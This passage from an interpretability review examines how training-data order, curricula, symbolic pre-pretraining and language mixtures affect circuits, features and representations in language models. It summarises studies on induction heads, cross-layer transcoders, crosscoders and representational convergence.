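The balanced networks handle both tasks through the attention keys. With the shifting mixture, copy-first depends mostly on the keys and copy-last mostly on the feed-forward block, but the two circuits overlap. Restoring the keys and values together is enough to recover copy-last completely, although the ablation showed that the network can also perform this task without the attention block.

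Neither group is clearly easier to interpret. In networks trained on the shifting mixture, a researcher can assign each task mainly to one component, and a linear probe can identify the current task from the activations. In the balanced networks, the activations for the two tasks point in almost the same direction before fine-tuning. But the balanced circuit needs less explanation and varies much less from network to network. The standard deviation of recovery from the keys or the feed-forward block was less than one percentage point across balanced networks, compared with 21 to 37 points across the others. An accurate account of one network trained on the shifting mixture may therefore describe another poorly.

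### Fine-tuning, and whether order is the cause

Separate circuits are more clearly useful when someone wants to change one behaviour without affecting another. Bruijns and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to refuse one of the tasks, and included some examples of the other task with their normal answers in the fine-tuning data. Networks from the shifting mixture rarely refused the wrong task. The balanced networks often did so early in fine-tuning, but later recovered. Patching the fine-tuned networks showed that refusal relied on the same components that had solved the tasks before.

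Across all the settings Bruijns and colleagues tried, two-layer networks with more specialised components also tended to show less of this mistaken refusal, with a correlation of −0.70. The correlation was weaker in four-layer networks, at −0.21. They say it isn't clear how far these effects extend to larger models, which have to learn many tasks at once.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of order. With a constant 15:85 mixture, all five networks learned both tasks and made few mistaken refusals, probably because a network learns the more common task first even when the data are shuffled. Language models similarly acquire words in an order that depends mainly on how often the words appear in the corpus, according to research that Barez and colleagues review. So even a shuffled corpus leads a model to learn some things before others. The two groups also trained on different proportions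 of each task. On the schedule that Bruijns and colleagues describe, copy-last makes up about two-thirds of the shifting mixture over the whole run and half of the balanced one.

Their second experiment controls for this. Its sentences describe invented people, and five rules link some of the details, such as a rule that anyone named Alice must be a builder. For one group of four-layer networks, 40 percent of the sentences broke a rule throughout training. For another, the share rose from 5 to 80 percent during training but still averaged 40 percent. Both groups were then fine-tuned on sentences that followed the rules.

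When the fine-tuned networks generated text freely, both groups almost never broke a rule. They differed on prompts designed to trigger a rule, such as "This person is named Alice and works as a". Networks trained on the rising schedule, which had few violations early on, gave less probability to wrong answers than the balanced networks did. They also attended more strongly to the name in their first layer, and removing that connection damaged their rule-following more than it did in the balanced group. The balanced networks spread more of the computation over later layers. A researcher looking for the rule would therefore find more of it in one place after the rising schedule.

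The schedule in which violations rose from 5 to 80 percent did as well as a constant 5 percent, while the reverse schedule did as poorly as a constant 80 percent. Because the two schedules differ only in order, this is fairly strong evidence that order alone can affect what fine-tuning achieves.

### Sorting a real corpus

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested the effect of data order at a more realistic scale. They trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a corpus that includes web pages, scientific papers and code. The models used the architecture and settings of Pythia, a standard family of research models. They cut the corpus into samples of 2,048 tokens and either shuffled the samples or sorted them by one of three scores: the age at which people typically learn the words, how common the words are, or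 how varied the verbs are. All the models saw the same samples.

To compare how training progressed, they calculated 14 statistics from each saved checkpoint, such as the overall size of the weights. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which divides a series of measurements into a small number of recurring states. The 14-million-parameter models went through the same sequence of phases under all four data orders, but spent different amounts of time in each phase.

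Sorting did make training more stable in small models. When models of up to 160 million parameters were trained on shuffled data, their loss rose late in training, and a few directions came to dominate the matrix that converts activations into next-token predictions. This did not happen with sorted data. The differences almost disappeared at 410 million parameters and were also small in a partial comparison at one billion.

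The effects on grammar were mixed. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 percentage points on average, but didn't help at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency reduced accuracy on superlative quantifiers, such as "at least", by about 14 points. The direction of sorting mattered, since reversing the verb-variety order in a small model removed much of the accuracy gain. But sorting also changes when each source appears. The frequency order, for instance, puts more code early and more general web text late, so Elgaar and Amiri can't separate the effect of the language's difficulty from that of its subject matter.

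These results are compatible with the copying experiment because they measure something much coarser. Statistics of whole weight matrices can't show whether two tasks share a circuit, and two models could pass through the same phases even if the tasks share a circuit in only one of them. The copying tasks also require opposite answers to the same string, so training strongly favors either keeping the tasks separate or learning a common way to choose between them, whereas sorting web text by its vocabulary creates no such conflict.

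Order often has little effect on overall performance. In *What Should Data Teach?* (2026), presenting the same warm-up data in three orders gave perplexities of 7.67, 7.69 and 7.70, a spread of less than half a percent. By contrast, *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) describes a case where order determined whether a network generalized. The task was arithmetic modulo 9,973, and the training set covered 0.3 percent of the possible inputs. A network whose data was reshuffled for each pass had a test accuracy of 0.30 percent after 5,000 passes. Two networks, each trained with its own fixed order, reached 99.5 percent after 487 and 659 passes, and one of those orders was random.

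Training order also shaped the successful representation. Prieto and colleagues found that networks that do modular arithmetic often place the numbers on circles. Each circle has a frequency, which is how many times the numbers go around it as they increase. LeDoux found that the structure of the training order determined the main frequency, which was the same for every random seed. Someone who fully understood the circle still couldn't explain its frequency without knowing the training order. However, the effect depends on repeating the same order hundreds of times, and language models see most of their training text only once or a few times.

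### A direction for when the model learned something

The order of training data can leave a trace that is easy to read but unrelated to meaning. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) replaced the names in facts about 16,000 famous people with invented ones, so that the model couldn't recognise anyone from pretraining. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model, on the facts about each group in turn.

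They then averaged the model's activations on questions about each group. Along one direction, the six averages lined up in the order the model had trained on the groups. A linear probe distinguished the first group from the last with about 90 percent accuracy, even for people it had not been fitted on. When the model trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, the probe did no better than chance.

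The direction mostly tracks how recently the model was trained on a group. Training again on an earlier group moved that group to the "most recent" end. The amount of training also matters, since a group that got 15 passes instead of five moved further along the direction. After 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, the probe could still distinguish the first group from the last with 63 percent accuracy, although the model had been trained on both equally recently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that differences in loss, confidence or the size of the activations did not fully explain the signal.

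The same direction appeared in four runs with different invented names, which suggests to the researchers that it already existed in the pretrained model. They haven't tested whether the stages of pretraining leave a similar trace. If the stages do, a curriculum could make probe results misleading. For example, if a developer added most of the medical text in the last tenth of training, a probe for medicine might partly detect recently learned material, much as Rathi and Radford's probes could detect unfamiliar material. The same check, with a second subject added equally late, would expose the problem.

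### Brackets, sorting and logic

The most extreme change of order is to begin with data that isn't language. In pre-pretraining, a model trains on symbolic sequences generated by a simple program before it trains on ordinary text. Researchers hope it will learn general operations, such as matching, remembering and combining, before it has to learn what words mean.

| Type of data | Example | What the model has to do |
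|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets (Dyck) | ( [ { } ] ) | Close the most recently opened bracket first |
| Shuffled brackets (Shuffle Dyck) | ( [ { ] ) } | Close every bracket, in any order |
| Set | 1 2 2 → 1 2 | Remove repeated symbols |
| Sort | 3 1 2 → 1 2 3 | Put the symbols in order |
| Union | 1 2 and 2 3 → 1 2 3 | Merge two lists without repeats |

The symbols mean nothing in English, so researchers usually discard the vectors for individual tokens after this phase. They keep the attention and feed-forward weights and continue training those on text.

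*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) argues that such tasks are too narrow and uses logical derivations instead. A program builds each derivation backwards from its conclusion. To derive "Q or P", for example, it can use the constructive dilemma rule, which needs three premises: "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F". It can then derive each premise in the same way, using a library of 247 rules and up to ten rule applications. The model receives the premises, the steps so far and the conclusion, and has to produce the next step. The program also makes copies of each derivation with different letters, so the model can't rely on particular symbols.

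Cheng and colleagues compared four models with 254 million parameters. All four trained on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Before that, three of them trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of brackets, of logic, or of set, sort and union tasks.

| First phase | Perplexity on text | Accuracy on 17 language tasks | Relative fall in accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.18 | 77.3% | 24.7% |
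| Brackets | 11.07 | 80.3% | 22.0% |
| Set, sort and union | 11.09 | 76.8% | 31.6% |
| Logic | 11.07 | 87.4% | 14.4% |

The last column shows the effect of removing 40 percent of the weights. The method scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the activations it receives, then removes the lowest-scoring ones. The logic model was still as accurate after losing about a third of its weights as the complete model trained only on text.

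The logic model's advantage on the language tasks is large compared with a 1 percent improvement in perplexity. Some of that advantage may come from how Cheng and colleagues selected the tasks, since they kept only those on which at least one pre-pretrained model had reached 80 percent accuracy.

### Measuring rank and similarity

They also compared the models' internal representations, using the activations at the end of 15,000 text samples. One measure, RankMe, estimates how many directions the activations effectively use. Let pᵢ be the share of the total variance that lies along the i-th principal component. Then

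RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four directions each carry a quarter of the variance, RankMe is 4. If one carries 70 percent and the other three carry 10 percent each, RankMe is about 2.6. A second measure, spectral decay, describes how steeply the variance falls from the strongest direction to the weakest.

For weights, they used the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches its main directions. With singular values of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 12/9, or about 1.3.

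The last measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two layers. If X and Y hold their activations on the same inputs, with each column's average subtracted,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two sets of activations are identical apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

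Late in training, the logic model had the lowest RankMe of the four, and its variance was most concentrated in the middle and upper layers. The stable rank of its weights fell throughout the logic phase, while stable rank soon levelled off in the other two symbolic phases. All four models developed blocks of neighbouring layers with similar activations, but these were clearest in the logic model. Its middle layers differed most from those of the model trained only on text.

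These results come from a single run of each model. Cheng and colleagues repeated training on the first 10 billion tokens of text with three seeds and found nearly the same pattern of similarity between layers each time, with correlations above 0.99. They did not report repeating the rank or pruning results.

### Why low rank is not interpretability

Cheng and colleagues describe the logic model's representations as more structured, compact and modular, but none of these measures tests whether the representations are easier to interpret.

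The three layouts in the first section show why. Suppose "French" and "code" occur independently and vary equally. RankMe is 2 in both the aligned layout, where each neuron encodes one feature, and the rotated layout, where both neurons are polysemantic. The CKA between these two layouts is 1. Neither measure changes under rotation, so neither can distinguish monosemantic from polysemantic neurons. In the overlapping layout, which has the most interference, RankMe falls to 1.65.

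Low rank can also have other causes. A model might not represent some features, or a few broad properties might account for most of the variance, as in the clustered word networks of Prieto and colleagues. Concentration can also be a sign of failure, as in the small models of Elgaar and Amiri, where it appeared in the output matrix as performance got worse.

Tolerance of pruning has a similar problem. The logic model has 220 million parameters outside its token vectors, so removing a third still leaves nearly 150 million. A model may also tolerate pruning because several parts can do the same job. This redundancy makes circuits harder to find, since ablating any one part has little effect. In the copy-last task, for example, the attention block could solve the task but was not necessary.

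Clear blocks of layers might still help a researcher decide where to look for features or circuits, but Cheng and colleagues did not search for any.

### Moving parts between models

Experiments that transfer individual components come closer to showing what a network retains from training on symbolic data. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained very small transformers on one symbolic task. They then copied only the attention layers, or only the feed-forward layers, into a new network whose other weights were random, and trained that network on a different task.

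Keeping only some of the pretrained weights often worked better than keeping all of them. In one test, the model had to find an item in a long list. After training to repeat its input, a model that kept all its weights reached 18.8 percent accuracy, while one that kept only the attention layers reached 99.0 percent. The attention layers had apparently learned something general, while the feed-forward layers had learned something that interfered with the task.

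The researchers also combined attention layers from a model trained on the set task with feed-forward layers from one trained on a cellular automaton, a row of ones and zeros in which a fixed rule sets each new value from its neighbours. The table shows percent accuracy after further training.

| Source of the starting weights | Find an item | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
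| Set, all layers | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Set, attention only | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| Automaton, all layers | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Automaton, feed-forward only | 8.7 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 77.1 |
| Set attention with automaton feed-forward | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

Only the combined network did well on all four tasks. Some results varied widely between seeds, so the smaller differences mean little.

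Starting weights can also help simply because their overall size is better. To test for this, Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys any pattern. Most of the benefit disappeared on the search and addition tasks. More of it remained on sorting and language modelling, so better-sized weights may explain part of the gain there.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ran further controls in *Procedural Pretraining* and extended the method to models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. In their small models, the benefit disappeared when they shuffled the symbols in the training sequences, and also when they replaced the symbolic phase with a penalty that only made attention more sharply focused. In larger models, the attention layers mattered more for code and the feed-forward layers mattered more for ordinary language. The feed-forward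 result is surprising because many researchers think those layers store facts, and symbolic data contain none.

This is evidence of a limited kind of modularity: useful structure sits in one type of layer, and researchers can transfer it. But the attention layers together are much larger than a circuit, and the experiments don't identify what these layers compute. Researchers also trained the whole network after each transfer, so the parts may not have stayed separate.

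*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) tests whether a model still uses the structure after training on text. It identifies the half of the attention heads that matter most for shuffled brackets. After further training on natural language, keeping only these heads preserves performance better than keeping only the other half or a random half. Some heads that handle word forms, such as verb endings, seem to lie outside this group. The finding is modestly useful for interpretability because researchers can use the symbolic phase to choose in advance which heads to examine for sentence structure.

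### More text, smaller benefits

In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (October 2026), Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues questioned whether the symbolic phase is worth having. They first examined *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), which generates its data from grids of symbols. At each step, a small random neural network updates every cell according to its neighbours. Stern and colleagues reproduced one of the reported gains, a 5.4 percent improvement in perplexity for a 400-million-parameter model. When they reduced the spread of the random starting values for the token vectors from 1 to 0.02, the model without pre-pretraining improved by 9 percent, and the gap between it and the pre-pretrained model disappeared.

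When all the models had better starting values, the symbolic phase still helped if natural text was scarce. A model with 336 million parameters benefited if it then trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by one billion tokens. In these comparisons, the models with a symbolic phase used extra computation. When Stern and colleagues held total computation constant, the symbolic phase never gave a lower loss on natural text than training only on text, even if that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens many times.

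Other re-tests also had mixed results. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested training on bracket languages before English and five other European languages and found that it doesn't always help. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), shuffled brackets raised scores in some categories of grammar by up to 5 points and lowered them in others by up to 6.

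Stern and colleagues think forgetting may be part of the reason. They found that models' ability to predict the data from the first phase began to decline as soon as training switched to natural text. When the same kind of data instead made up 5 percent of every batch, models kept improving at predicting it, but their loss on ordinary text did not improve significantly.

A model that gets worse at predicting brackets may still retain the structure it learned from them, because the attention heads that matched brackets could now be matching clauses. The bracket heads in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* support this possibility. Stern and colleagues reply that the decline also occurred in models trained first on program code, which shares many words with ordinary text, so the models probably lost more than unused symbols.

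Their study did not include logical derivations, and it measured performance but not representations. The lower rank that Cheng and colleagues found after 100 billion tokens could therefore be real even if the performance gain depends on how the weights start out. But the order of the data may not have caused the lower rank. Cheng and colleagues had no model that saw the same derivations mixed into its ordinary text throughout training. If such a model had equally low-rank activations and equally clear blocks of layers, the cause would be the logic data themselves rather than their position in training.

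## When data changes the timing of a structure but not its final form

Most comparisons between corpora examine two models after a fixed number of training tokens. Any difference could be permanent, or one model could just be further along. The claim that composition matters little can mean that different corpora eventually lead to the same structures, that those structures form equally fast, or that models represent rare content equally well whatever the mixture. Each version needs its own evidence. The claim about final structure has good support for a few very general structures, although curricula such as those of Bruijns and colleagues can leave networks with different final circuits. The claim about speed is false for the structures that researchers have tested by retraining, and there is some evidence against the claim about rare content.

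### Tracing an attention head to its training data

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences, predicting B after A B … A. If a text contains "Miles Davis" and later "Miles" again, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Miles" and makes "Davis" more likely. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from each token to the one before it and so stores at "Davis" the information that the preceding token was "Miles". The induction head uses this information to locate "Davis" when "Miles" appears again.

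Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, set out to find which training samples produce these heads. They used influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one sample had counted slightly more during training. The influence of sample z on some measured quantity f is

influence(z) = −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the sample, which measures how that loss changes with each weight. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the overall loss, and ∇f measures how f changes with the weights. Read from right to left, the formula estimates how the sample would move the weights and then how that movement would change f.

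Usually f is the loss on a test example, and the gradients cover the whole network. Chen and colleagues instead chose an f that measures what a single component does, and restricted the gradients and the Hessian to that component's own weights. For an induction head, they fed the model repeated sequences of random tokens and measured how much the head's output raised the score of the correct next token. Because the tokens are random, the head can't do well by recalling familiar phrases.

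Suppose a head has only one weight, increasing that weight improves f at a rate of 3, and the curvature is 4. A sample whose loss falls at a rate of 2 as the weight increases has a gradient of −2. Its influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5, so training more on it should strengthen the head. A sample with a gradient of 1 has an influence of −0.75, so training more on it should weaken the head.

The real Hessian is too large to invert, so Chen and colleagues approximated it. Their formula also leaves out indirect effects. A sample that strengthens the previous-token head would also help the induction head, but the formula doesn't count this as influence on the induction head. The scores are therefore only predictions of the effects of retraining.

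### Retraining with and without the influential samples

To test these predictions, Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They scored every training sample in the period when the heads form. For the induction head in the smallest model, this period was steps 1,000 to 1,999, which contain about a million samples. In some runs they effectively deleted the highest-scoring samples by ignoring their gradients, and in others they inserted extra copies of them. Each change involved at most about 10 percent of the samples in the period.

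Deletion delayed or suppressed induction heads and previous-token heads, and duplication made them form sooner. This happened at all four sizes. Deleting or adding the same number of random samples had almost no effect.

The training samples that most influenced induction heads were highly repetitive. They included XML files that repeat the same tags and long encoded strings, LaTeX documents full of repeated commands, program code, database rows and junk such as "AczgAczgAczg". A filter for text quality would probably remove some of this material, even though it helps a useful mechanism form.

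Short repeated phrases don't fully explain the effect. Chen and colleagues built a stricter control from samples that matched the influential ones in repeated two- and three-token phrases, entropy and subject area. Adding these samples strengthened the induction head less than adding the influential ones did. Samples chosen for their influence on one induction head also strengthened or weakened the other induction heads, but affected other kinds of heads much less.

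The changes also affected behaviour. Models normally predict late tokens in a passage better than early ones because more context is available. This advantage was smaller when the induction heads formed late and larger when they formed early. That is better evidence of a causal link than the earlier observation that the two appear together. But the repetitive samples could also have improved the use of context in some other way, a possibility Chen and colleagues leave open.

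### Same mechanism, different schedule

The models trained with samples deleted and those trained with samples duplicated eventually reached comparable head scores. The head formed even though the deletion removed much of what the method counts as support for it, since the top 10 percent of samples had accounted for up to half of the total influence.

Influential samples were also spread evenly through the period, with no burst just before the heads appeared. Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later, and these worked about as well. They conclude that support for the head accumulates steadily until the head forms suddenly, and that repetitive text makes it form sooner.

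In the most extreme test, Chen and colleagues ignored the gradients from a random 95 percent of samples, and the head's score still rose substantially. This result is more informative about the amount of data than about its composition, because the remaining samples, about 51 per training step, were randomly chosen and so contained the same share of repetitive text as before. Training on fewer samples per step also makes each update noisier but not necessarily smaller, because Pythia's optimiser rescales its updates. The test shows that no particular small set of documents is essential. Training on a corpus with almost no repetition would test whether the head depends on repetition, but Chen and colleagues did not do this.

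The claim that the final structure is the same has two further limits. The extended training curve for the smallest model ends at step 3,000, while a full Pythia run has 143,000 steps, so "final" here means after the head's rapid growth has levelled off. The mechanism can also end up in different heads. In the smallest model, the interventions changed the scores of individual heads by about 0.1 at most, but in the largest, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger, as if they had taken over its role. A map of the induction heads in one version of the largest model might therefore be wrong for another version.

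Induction heads are also an unusually favourable case for the idea that composition matters little, because nearly every kind of text contains repetition. If a structure forms only after the model has seen a certain number of relevant examples, halving their frequency doubles the time it takes to form. Repetition is common enough that induction heads still form early in training, but training may end before a structure for a rare concept has formed, in which case the data affects the final model as well as the timing.

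### Generating text that speeds up the heads

Chen and colleagues also tried to speed up the heads with artificial text. They took the 2,000 most influential samples for the 14-million-parameter model and had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, describe their structure as templates, which gave about 900 distinct patterns. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a small program for each pattern to generate new samples, which Chen and colleagues inserted during training. The table shows the head's score at the end of the period studied.

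| Model | Synthetic samples added | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Patterns from the smallest model worked at every size. On the 160-million-parameter model, they worked better than patterns from that model's own influential samples, which raised the score only to 0.521. A developer might therefore be able to save compute by using a small model to identify useful data. The additions did not noticeably harm general language modelling or factual recall.

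The variety of the samples also mattered. In the smallest model, synthetic samples worked better than natural ones up to 50,000 samples, but natural samples worked better at 100,000. Chen and colleagues think the templates used to make the synthetic samples were no longer producing new material by then.

They applied the influence scores to two larger models, OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, without retraining them. The top-ranked samples looked plausible and somewhat more abstract, with repeated templates, monthly tables and lists of similar search queries. This evidence is only qualitative, and it doesn't show that these samples affect the larger models' heads or that the heads would reach the same strength without them.

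### Five languages in different proportions

Multilingual models provide a test with much larger changes in composition. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the data, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. A fifth model was trained without English. All the models used the same tokenizer, which was trained on equal amounts of the five languages.

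To look inside the models, they used cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, so it can stand in for the block's computation. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

zᵢ = ReLU(Eᵢhᵢ + bᵢ)

m̂ₖ = Σᵢ≤ₖ Dᵢ→ₖ zᵢ + cₖ

Here hᵢ is the input to the feed-forward block at layer i, zᵢ lists the activities of the features that read from that layer, and m̂ₖ is the predicted output of the block at layer k. E and D are weight matrices, and b and c are constants. A feature that affects several layers needs to appear only once, which makes it easier to trace a path from the input to the prediction. Harrasse and colleagues trained every transcoder on equal amounts of the five languages so that the transcoders would not favour the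 dominant language.

They then calculated how multilingual each feature is. If p_l is the share of a feature's active text sequences that are in language l, the score is the entropy of these shares, divided by its maximum:

H = −Σ p_l ln p_l / ln 5

This is the measure Heap and colleagues applied to tokens, rescaled so that a feature active in only one language scores 0 and a feature active equally often in all five scores 1. A feature active equally often in French and German, and in no other language, scores ln 2 / ln 5, or about 0.43.

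In every 12-layer model, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. The model trained without English had the same pattern and peaked at layers 5 and 6. The middle layers therefore don't need English, or any dominant language, to develop features that several languages share. Llama 3.2 1B, which was developed separately, had a similar pattern.

Harrasse and colleagues trained 4-layer models on TinyStories translated into the same languages. These models did not develop a distinct shared region, as their scores were about equal in all layers. They take this to mean that a model needs a minimum size to develop one. That seems plausible, but the small models also learned from much simpler text, so size may not be the only cause.

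A high score doesn't prove that a feature has one meaning across languages, because a polysemantic feature that responds to unrelated words in all five would also score 1. Better evidence comes from attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another and the prediction. When the models completed "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four" in different languages, the graphs contained groups of middle-layer features with similar meanings across languages. For prepositions and similar function words, the models relied mostly on features specific to one language.

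Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space an architectural property. They show that it persists through large changes in language proportions, but every mixture contained at least four languages, and they did not train the 12-layer models on radically different subject matter or without any parallel topics. They also report that the overlap between English features and those of the other languages rose from 77 to 84 percent as the English share increased, which would mean that composition does affect the shared space. But these figures are hard to interpret, because they define a feature as belonging to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. Two languages could then share a feature only if each supplied exactly half of the sequences, so overlaps of about 80 percent aren't possible.

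### Arabic at 2.5 percent

The models' general layout stayed the same, but their handling of individual concepts changed. In the 90 percent English mixture, each of the other languages made up only 2.5 percent of the data. In most languages, the prompt "The opposite of 'men' is" activated a group of features for men and women, but this group was missing from the Arabic graph. It did appear there with the 50 percent English mixture, where Arabic made up 12.5 percent. Adding the group's directions to the activations of the 90 percent English model restored the correct Arabic answer.

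The "missing" features may only be weak, because the graphs leave out features with small effects. Harrasse and colleagues also tried many intervention strengths and kept those that worked best, which makes success less surprising. Still, the result shows how a model can have a shared middle region and fail to use it properly for a language that was rare in its training data. An average over thousands of features would barely change if one group were absent.

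Giving each language 20 percent of the data didn't remove the gap entirely, and English still activated the relevant features more strongly. One likely reason is that the tokenizer splits Arabic words into more pieces than English words. 89 percent of the Arabic pieces have no meaning of their own, compared with 58 percent of the English ones, so the early layers have to reassemble the words before later layers can use them. Across languages, the amount of splitting had a correlation of −0.82 with the strength of the connections from the input to the features needed for the answer.

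More training on the same data mixture might close some of the gap. Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned models on individual languages and found the largest changes in the late layers, where features became stronger and better at producing words in the target language. This suggests that the shared region was already usable but the path from it to the output was weak. However, fine-tuning changes the composition of the data as well as the amount of training, so it can't show whether the original mixture would eventually have led to the same result.

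### When features form

Tracking features through training can show whether two models are likely to be at different stages. SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint are awkward for this, because their features can differ even when the model doesn't. A crosscoder avoids part of the problem by learning one set of features for several checkpoints at once:

f = σ(Σ_c E_c a_c + b)

â_c = D_c f + b_c

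The activations a_c come from the same text at each checkpoint c, and σ sets small or negative values to zero. All the checkpoints share the feature activities f, but each has its own decoder D_c. The length of a feature's column in D_c shows how strongly that checkpoint represents the feature. A penalty shrinks columns that don't help reconstruct the activations, so a feature that hasn't formed yet has a column of near-zero length.

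Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features existed in the randomly initialized network and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through training. Before that, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens follow which. More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31.

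In the larger model, features that depend on the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features between 10,000 and 100,000. Chen and colleagues saw induction heads before step 800 in their 160-million-parameter model. The two studies used models of different sizes and measured different things. A head can attend to the right place long before a particular middle layer has a feature that represents the repetition, so the step at which induction appears to form depends on the measure.

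Ge and colleagues also applied the capacity formula from the toy models to the crosscoder's features. The total fraction of available dimensions that the features used fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70 percent in the smaller model. They suggest that the network compresses its initial features to make room for new ones. Both models followed a similar trend, but they were trained on the same data, so we can't tell from them whether changing its composition would move the turning point.

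A feature's meaning and direction can settle at different times. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and matched features across checkpoints by their activations. About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training. By step 1,000, 73 percent of them were present in the smaller model and 59 percent in the larger. At that point, the features already responded to close to the same inputs as they did at the end of training, but their directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones.

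The early stability is partly a result of selection, because the researchers chose features whose activity matched across at least four checkpoints. Selection does not explain the change in direction, which matters in practice. Removing the 51 persistent features of the smaller model raised its loss by 0.90. Keeping them but replacing their final directions with those from step 1,000 raised it by 0.96, so using the old directions was no better than removing the features. A researcher could correctly identify what a feature responds to early in training and still be unable to use its early direction to steer the finished model.

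Features also keep changing after a model's performance levels off. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2026) studied subject–verb agreement, as in choosing "are" after "the teachers". Pythia-1B was over 90 percent accurate after 4 billion tokens and stayed there until training ended at 286 billion. At three checkpoints, the paper estimated how much switching off each feature would change the model's preference for the correct verb. The table shows each checkpoint's share of that effect, ignoring whether the feature helped or hurt.

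| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model moved from detecting particular fragments to detecting grammatical categories, and much of this shift happened while its accuracy barely changed. Matching models on accuracy, as a fair comparison of corpora often requires, therefore doesn't guarantee that they are at the same stage internally.

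Early in training, some features in the multilingual model BLOOM-1B were specific to one language, and later features were increasingly shared across several. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared a larger number of important features after 341 billion tokens than after 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer with them, and many of those Hindi shared were related to punctuation. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to these languages' more complex agreement rules or to their possible under-representation in the data. They examined only one middle layer, so other layers could have more shared features.

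### Do models converge whatever their data?

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the broadest version of the claim that composition matters little. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes it, representations of different kinds of data, such as text and images, become more similar as networks grow, which suggests that they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the hypothesis as also covering different architectures, datasets and training objectives. It calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

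The evidence depends on how similarity is measured. One common measure, neighbour overlap, finds the inputs closest to each input in one model and counts how many are also among the closest in the other. Suppose one model places four sentences along a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and another places them at 0, 1, 10 and 100. Every sentence has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is perfect, but the distances are very different.

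Such weaker forms of similarity have the best support. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that, after correcting for similarity expected by chance, neighbour overlap still grows with model size, but most of the growth in CKA disappears. This finding led to a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on which inputs are close to which. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that this is too modest, because models also agree on a global structure that connects the inputs. But it also reports much weaker convergence under a stricter comparison of actual distances.

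Some of the similarity may come from architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. The paper concludes that learning makes representations more different. But CKA is the measure that calibration affects most, so the safer conclusion is that a high score between trained models means little without an untrained baseline.

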